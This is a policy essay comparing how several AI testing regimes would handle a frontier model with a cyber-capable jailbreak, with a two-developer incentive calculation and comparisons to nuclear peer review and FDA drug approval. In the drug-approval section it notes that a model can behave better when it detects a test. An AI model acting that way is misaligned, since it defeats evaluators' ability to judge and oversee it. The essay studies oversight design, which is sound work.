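| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, before internal use or release | Required, by government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | – | Liability for unintended harm to third parties |
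| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Required, by independent verifiers | The new Commerce regulator, by refusing approval | – | – |

A rule's trigger affects which models it misses. Regulators can check a computing threshold before anyone tests the model, but a developer with better training methods may build a dangerous model below it. A threshold based on ability, like the one in the voluntary framework, tracks the danger more closely, but officials need access to the model to apply it. The EU combines the two approaches by letting the Commission designate models that fall below its computing threshold.

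### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company's tests show the model can break into well-defended networks, and the NSA confirms it crosses the classified cyber threshold. The company plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and put it on general sale in the United States and Europe on 1 April. On 20 February an outside tester finds a jailbreak that gives ordinary users most of the model's hacking ability. The company believes few attackers will discover the jailbreak and wants to keep both release dates.

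Under the voluntary framework, the company could have given the government access from 30 January, 30 days before the partner release. Officials could tell the company they consider the jailbreak serious, but the framework gives them no way to stop either release. If the company had declined to take part, officials might not have known about the jailbreak. They could still use another law, as they did with export controls in June, but the company could not predict this from the framework.

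SB 53 requires the company to publish its safety framework and a report on the model before release. Whether the company can legally release the model with serious jailbreaks unrepaired depends on what it promised in the framework. If it promised to repair them first, releasing on schedule breaks the law, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which the company earns in less than an hour. If it promised only to "consider" jailbreaks, it can probably release the model legally, as long as it does not mislead the public about the risk.

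In the EU, the company must reduce systemic risks whatever its own framework promises, so releasing the model with a known serious weakness could breach the AI Act and bring a fine of up to about $300 million. But the company does not need permission to release the model, and the Commission needs time to gather evidence and hear the company's reply, so the model might be on sale in Europe for weeks before any order arrives. The company could also avoid the risk of a fine by launching in the United States first. European defenders would then have to wait, while attackers in Europe looked for ways to reach the American service.

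Of the four, only the MONITOR Act would make the company wait. Verifiers would test the model, and the company could not release it until the regulator approved. If the regulator agreed that the jailbreak was serious, the company would have to fix it or persuade officials to accept the remaining risk. If the jailbreak was in fact minor, the company would lose sales and defenders would wait for a useful tool, with little benefit to anyone.

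The differences would be smaller if the tester had found nothing. The company could meet its release dates under the EU rules, SB 53 and the voluntary framework. Under MONITOR, its release dates would still depend on how quickly the regulator worked. If approval came on 1 June, the partners would get the model three months late, even though it had passed. The American AI Security Act would limit the delay. If the NSA received the model on 30 January, used its extension and then missed its deadline, the company could release the model after 31 March, in time for the general launch but not for the partners.

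If the company instead published the weights on 1 April, the Commission could still order a recall and California could still seek a fine, but neither could retrieve copies already downloaded. Only a decision before that date would keep the model from attackers. The voluntary framework lets officials advise the company before then, and MONITOR would let a regulator refuse to allow the release.

None of the four rules would reliably prevent an accident in January, while the company was still testing the model internally. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments, but a summary may reach the state after the accident. The EU rules could make the company prepare for the danger if it had already planned a European release. MONITOR's approval comes before release, but by then the company's own staff and agents may have used the model for months. The SAFE draft would bring in government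 evaluators before internal use, but their first tests would be on a model whose behaviour nobody yet knew.

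## When does voluntary testing work, and when does it need the force of law?

Supporters of voluntary and of compulsory testing both want outsiders to examine the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen when a developer refuses a test, starts it too late or ignores the result.

### The case for voluntary testing

President Trump, the most powerful supporter of voluntary arrangements, has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited the risk that China will catch up, according to the Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic replies that tighter export controls would protect the American lead and give companies time to be careful. The best arguments for voluntary testing, however, do not depend on China.

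Voluntary testing can start as soon as a developer and a tester sign an agreement. CAISI has run dozens of tests this way, although Congress has passed no law on the subject. But the quick start helps only with developers that sign, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic did. The speed of voluntary testing is a reason to begin now, but not to avoid legislation, because the tests can continue while Congress writes a law.

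Voluntary rules can also change as quickly as the models do. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July. One revision covered the case where AI speeds up research but progress stays level because something else is slowing it down. Congress could not have settled that within weeks. But the same speed also lets a company weaken its rules. A law can also leave the details to an agency, which can revise them faster than Congress can.

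Engineers may tell an invited tester about a problem that they would hide from a regulator that could fine them. METR obtained, by agreement, models' written reasoning and non-public information about monitoring, whereas a company under compulsion might hand over only what the law requires. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping some testing voluntary. But the company then decides when to stop being frank, as OpenAI did when it barred Transluce from publishing results about internal models.

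Finally, a law might lock in a bad test for years. Anthropic wrote in February that its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed them. A legislature would have faced the same difficulty and been slower to correct a mistake. The European Union requires an evaluation without naming a benchmark, which avoids outdated tests but leaves regulators and companies to argue over whether a particular evaluation was good enough.

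### The case for compulsion

Representative Josh Gottheimer says voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues more broadly that technology executives cannot reliably police themselves, the Associated Press reported. Nat Purser's institute favours mandatory audits.

Supporters of mandatory testing can point out that a developer may decline a voluntary test, delay it or withdraw halfway. Even Amodei, who welcomed the White House accord, says that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public. Defenders of the current system can reply that refusing the government is risky, as Anthropic learned when it lost its best models to export controls. But Anthropic had already cooperated with government testers, and if cooperating doesn't protect a company from such measures, others have little reason to start.

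Critics also object that nobody can block a release under the voluntary framework. Supporters reply that officials can use other powers, and that blocking a safe model leaves defenders without a useful tool. This reply fails for models with public weights, because officials would have to act before publication and might not have seen the model by then.

Voluntary testers may also have to keep their results secret, and making testing mandatory would not necessarily change this. Gottheimer's bill would send models to the National Security Agency, which has good reasons to classify what it finds, and California already receives summaries of internal risks that the public cannot read. A legislature that wants the results published has to require publication as well as testing.

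The remaining argument for requiring tests by law is that a company gains on its rivals by skipping one. A simple calculation shows when this is true.

### Two developers and one test

Suppose that testing a model costs a developer 4 and benefits each of two developers by 3. The other developer benefits because an accident at either company would damage the whole industry's reputation and might bring harsher laws. In each cell of the table, the first number is what developer A gets and the second is what developer B gets.

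| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A skips the test | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by skipping and 2 by testing. If B skips, A gets 0 by skipping and loses 1 by testing. Skipping is better by 1 whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so neither tests. Both end up with 0, although they would have had 2 each if both had tested.

A penalty above 1 for skipping reverses this. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer that skips gets 1.5 if its rival tests and −1.5 if its rival does not, so testing is better in both cases. A private reward of 1.5 for testing has the same effect. If the regulator catches only half of the developers that skip, the penalty must be above 2.

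The penalty also has to depend on how good the test is. Suppose a token test leaves a developer 0.5 worse off and helps nobody, while a real test leaves it 1 worse off, counting only the effects of its own test. If the law imposes a penalty of 2 only for running no test at all, both developers will choose the token test and lose 0.5 each, which is worse than having no law.

Developers also face the same choice with every new model, so each could promise to test for as long as the other does. A developer that broke this promise would gain 1 once and then lose 2 at every later release. It gains nothing overall by breaking the promise if it values each release at least a third as much as the one before. But each developer must be able to see whether the other tested, which is difficult if the results are secret. The promise also fails if a developer thinks a single release could put it permanently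 ahead.

Developers run many tests without any law requiring them. Some tests bring the developer more than they cost by finding faults that would drive customers away. In the example, a developer that gained 5 from its own test would run it whatever its rival did. The calculation applies best to tests for rare disasters that would mostly harm people who are not customers.

### Are the rewards for testing large enough?

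Delaying a release for testing can cost a developer more than the test itself. If a company has $10 billion in annual revenue and a new model would raise that by 10%, a test that delays the release by 30 days would cost it about $82 million in sales. A test that runs alongside other preparations may cause no delay and cost far less.

Comparing penalties and rewards with the cost of delay is a rough way to judge them. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not outweigh a delay that costs $82 million. The EU's maximum fine for this company would be $300 million, which would outweigh the delay if the company saw at least a 27% chance of having to pay it.

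Government contracts could be worth that much, but officials do not clearly award them for testing. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, CNA reported, although the company was one of the first two to sign a testing agreement with the government.

Legal protection could also be a valuable reward. A 0.1% chance of a $100 billion court judgment has an expected cost of $100 million, so a company might accept a 30-day delay to remove that risk. However, InfoCom reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the new rules.

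Insurers could charge developers less if their models pass demanding tests, but to set those premiums they need some idea of how often disasters happen. They would have to price the risk of AI models that are a few months old, without the decades of operating history that nuclear insurers can study.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies more on reputation. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and their rivals copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says other companies nearly always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

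The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic is at the same time encouraging its rivals to race towards more powerful models. Reputation probably persuades companies to run cheap, visible tests. There is less reason to think it would make a company give up a month of sales for a test that few customers or recruits will hear about.

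### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

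Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the commitment to share information with governments, which they did through their testing agreements, and only they had tested for all the kinds of risk on the list.

Protection of model weights was the weakest area, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports. Some of these companies barely develop models and may have had few weights to protect. The researchers counted missing evidence as failure, so others may have scored zero despite having good security that they hadn't disclosed.

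The scores therefore measure how much companies can show they have done, not whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have planned the same work anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which made nobody responsible for checking them. The record on government testing has improved since 2024, as more companies have signed agreements with CAISI.

Companies made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Eight of the 20 companies that signed had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

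Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted six companies. The counts probably differ because METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. On either count, at least six companies had not done something that required only writing a document.

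Stelling and colleagues also scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness was not due to a lack of known methods.

These scores do not measure how well companies kept the Seoul promises, because the criteria require more than the promises did. The researchers also scored documents rather than conduct, and they used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Their examples are more informative than the averages. xAI promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, which the final version left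 out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. The policy tied each level of capability to a set of protections, and the company pledged to stop developing and releasing stronger models if it could not put the protections in place. On 24 February 2026 it removed that pledge.

Anthropic gave three reasons. It could not always tell whether a model had reached a threshold, so its test results were weak grounds for asking other companies to act. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. And the company thought it could not, on its own, meet the strictest requirements, such as security that would withstand the most capable foreign intelligence agencies.

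The problem in the two-developer calculation was behind all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive similarly told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

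The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. They also note that the pledge gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

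Anthropic added regular risk reports and kept its existing protections and some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead with a model that could do the work of a top research team, it will delay that model until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all its serious competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. These promises resemble the agreement between two developers who each test provided the other does. They do not cover a close race against a careless rival, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most.

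Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of race had not yet happened, but it gave up the pledge because it expected to face one. Nobody broke a law, and the company announced the change publicly. The episode is strong evidence that a company can drop a voluntary promise shortly before the promise becomes hard to keep.

### Pauses that no law required

Developers have also paused training or withheld models when they did not have to. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach and never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its protections could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

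InfoCom adds that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect the weights. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

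These decisions count against the simple version of the two-developer calculation, in which neither developer gives up anything on its own. They were expensive, and the companies made them during a close race. But they came in a year of public break-ins by AI agents, with several bills before Congress, so the companies may have hoped to avoid something worse. Each company also decided for itself how long its pause would last.

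Anthropic's plans suggest how far a company will go on its own. It intends to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The shorter period may be a sensible first trial, but the calculation also predicts that a company will choose a shorter delay voluntarily, because waiting sets it back less when its rivals have to wait too.

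### Peer review among nuclear operators

The US nuclear industry is the best-known example of companies that successfully inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the industry's operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, question them, and compare the plant with the best in the industry rather than with the legal minimum.

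INPO keeps its reports confidential, which helps staff to speak openly. The operators' chief executives learn how each other's plants have done, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose opinion matters to him. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's first years, traces this pressure to a shared fear that one more serious accident could destroy the industry. Operators also face financial pressure, because the industry's insurer considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums.

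Rees also describes a case in which peer pressure was not enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little until the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. The NRC had learned that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO told the company that its senior management was to blame, and the chairman and the president left in 1988.

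A regulator with this power can still fail to use it. In late 2001, the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had given too much weight to the owner's costs.

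AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since an attack involving one company's model could bring harsh laws for all of them. In other ways they are poor candidates for peer review. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and each would be reluctant to let the other's engineers study its training methods. Independent evaluators can replace peers, but they have never run a frontier developer.

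The technology differs too. A nuclear plant changes little in two years, while a frontier developer may release several models in that time. A model, unlike a plant, can also be copied. Most importantly, INPO's members could not operate without a licence from the NRC. An AI version of INPO without such a regulator behind it could advise developers, but they would not face a shutdown for ignoring the advice.

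### Drug approval

Drug approval is the usual model for people who want officials to decide whether a product can go on sale. An early US version worked much like the system in Gottheimer's bill. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or asked for more information.

In September 1960 a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60-day review period began again. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. These affected about 10,000 babies worldwide, but the United States escaped most of the harm because Kelsey had kept asking for evidence.

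While the application was pending, the company still gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, and some of their patients had affected babies. A developer that gives an unapproved model to its staff and partners could cause harm in the same way. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

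In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law. The actual number was less than half his estimate. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing and late drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. His estimate assumes the earlier trend would have continued, and critics have argued that drug research was slowing for other reasons.

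A reviewer has more reason to fear approving something dangerous than delaying something useful. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims are easy to find and Congress may hold hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug may never know that it could have saved them. The harm to defenders from delaying a cyber model would be similarly hard to see, because few people would attribute a breach at a hospital to its lack of a tool that was still under review.

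In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. Reviews became much faster. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched together just before the deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the paper's data. If the findings are right, a deadline can lead reviewers to approve a product before they are ready, which is a danger for any AI bill with a 30-day limit.

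Careful approval also misses some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had taken it by then. The tests before sale had been too small or too short to settle whether it carried that risk.

This kind of system is harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A drug stays the same through years of trials, while a model may have a successor within months. A model can also behave better when it detects a test, and attackers can look for ways to make it more dangerous after approval. But a drug mainly affects the person who takes it, who can weigh the risk with a doctor, whereas the victims of a cyberattack have no such choice. The case for public control is therefore stronger for AI than for drugs, even though the regulator has weaker evidence.

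### Combining voluntary and compulsory testing

Lawmakers could leave testing voluntary and give legal protection to companies that pass. This would attract developers without requiring a large new agency, and it would work best if they feared lawsuits. The US Supreme Court has reached different results on whether federal approval gives companies this kind of protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full federal approval shields the makers of high-risk medical devices from many state lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it held that FDA approval did not protect a drug company from a patient's claim that the warning label was inadequate.

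The device rule would be too generous for AI, because a test can miss a danger and a protected company would have less reason to look for it afterwards. A narrower rule could help a developer defend the work the tester checked but leave it liable for ignoring later warnings. It could also protect a company from punishment for a fault it reported promptly, which would preserve some of the frankness of voluntary testing. A careless developer might still decline the test, so this rule cannot be the only protection against a severe danger.

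A legal duty to use private testers prevents AI companies from refusing to have their models tested. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both take this approach, which lets the government use experts it could not easily hire, although officials would still have to run any tests based on secret attack methods. But a tester may want to please the company that pays it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit.

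For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and these factories reduced their pollution. A law on AI testing could require all three changes, although random assignment would be harder with so few qualified evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill forbids only payments that depend on the result, so an evaluator could still hope that a mild report would bring more work.

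A third possibility is to make testing compulsory only for models above a high threshold. This spares smaller developers and lets a regulator concentrate on a few models. But someone has to examine a model to know whether it is above the threshold. A short compulsory screening test for every large developer would deal with this, and only the models that did badly would need longer tests.

A high threshold for blocking a release may prevent officials from acting on early evidence. Safety advocates raised this objection to Anthropic's draft bill in October, and the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request for a court to block a dangerous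 model with insufficient safeguards. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes his reply and argues that he had missed the main problem.

A law could require less evidence for a short delay than for a long ban. Officials could delay a model's release for two weeks if a test gave them a specific reason for concern, but they would have to convince a judge to extend the delay. If the order was a mistake, the developer would lose two weeks of sales and defenders would lose two weeks of access. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the delay might be the only chance to stop the release.
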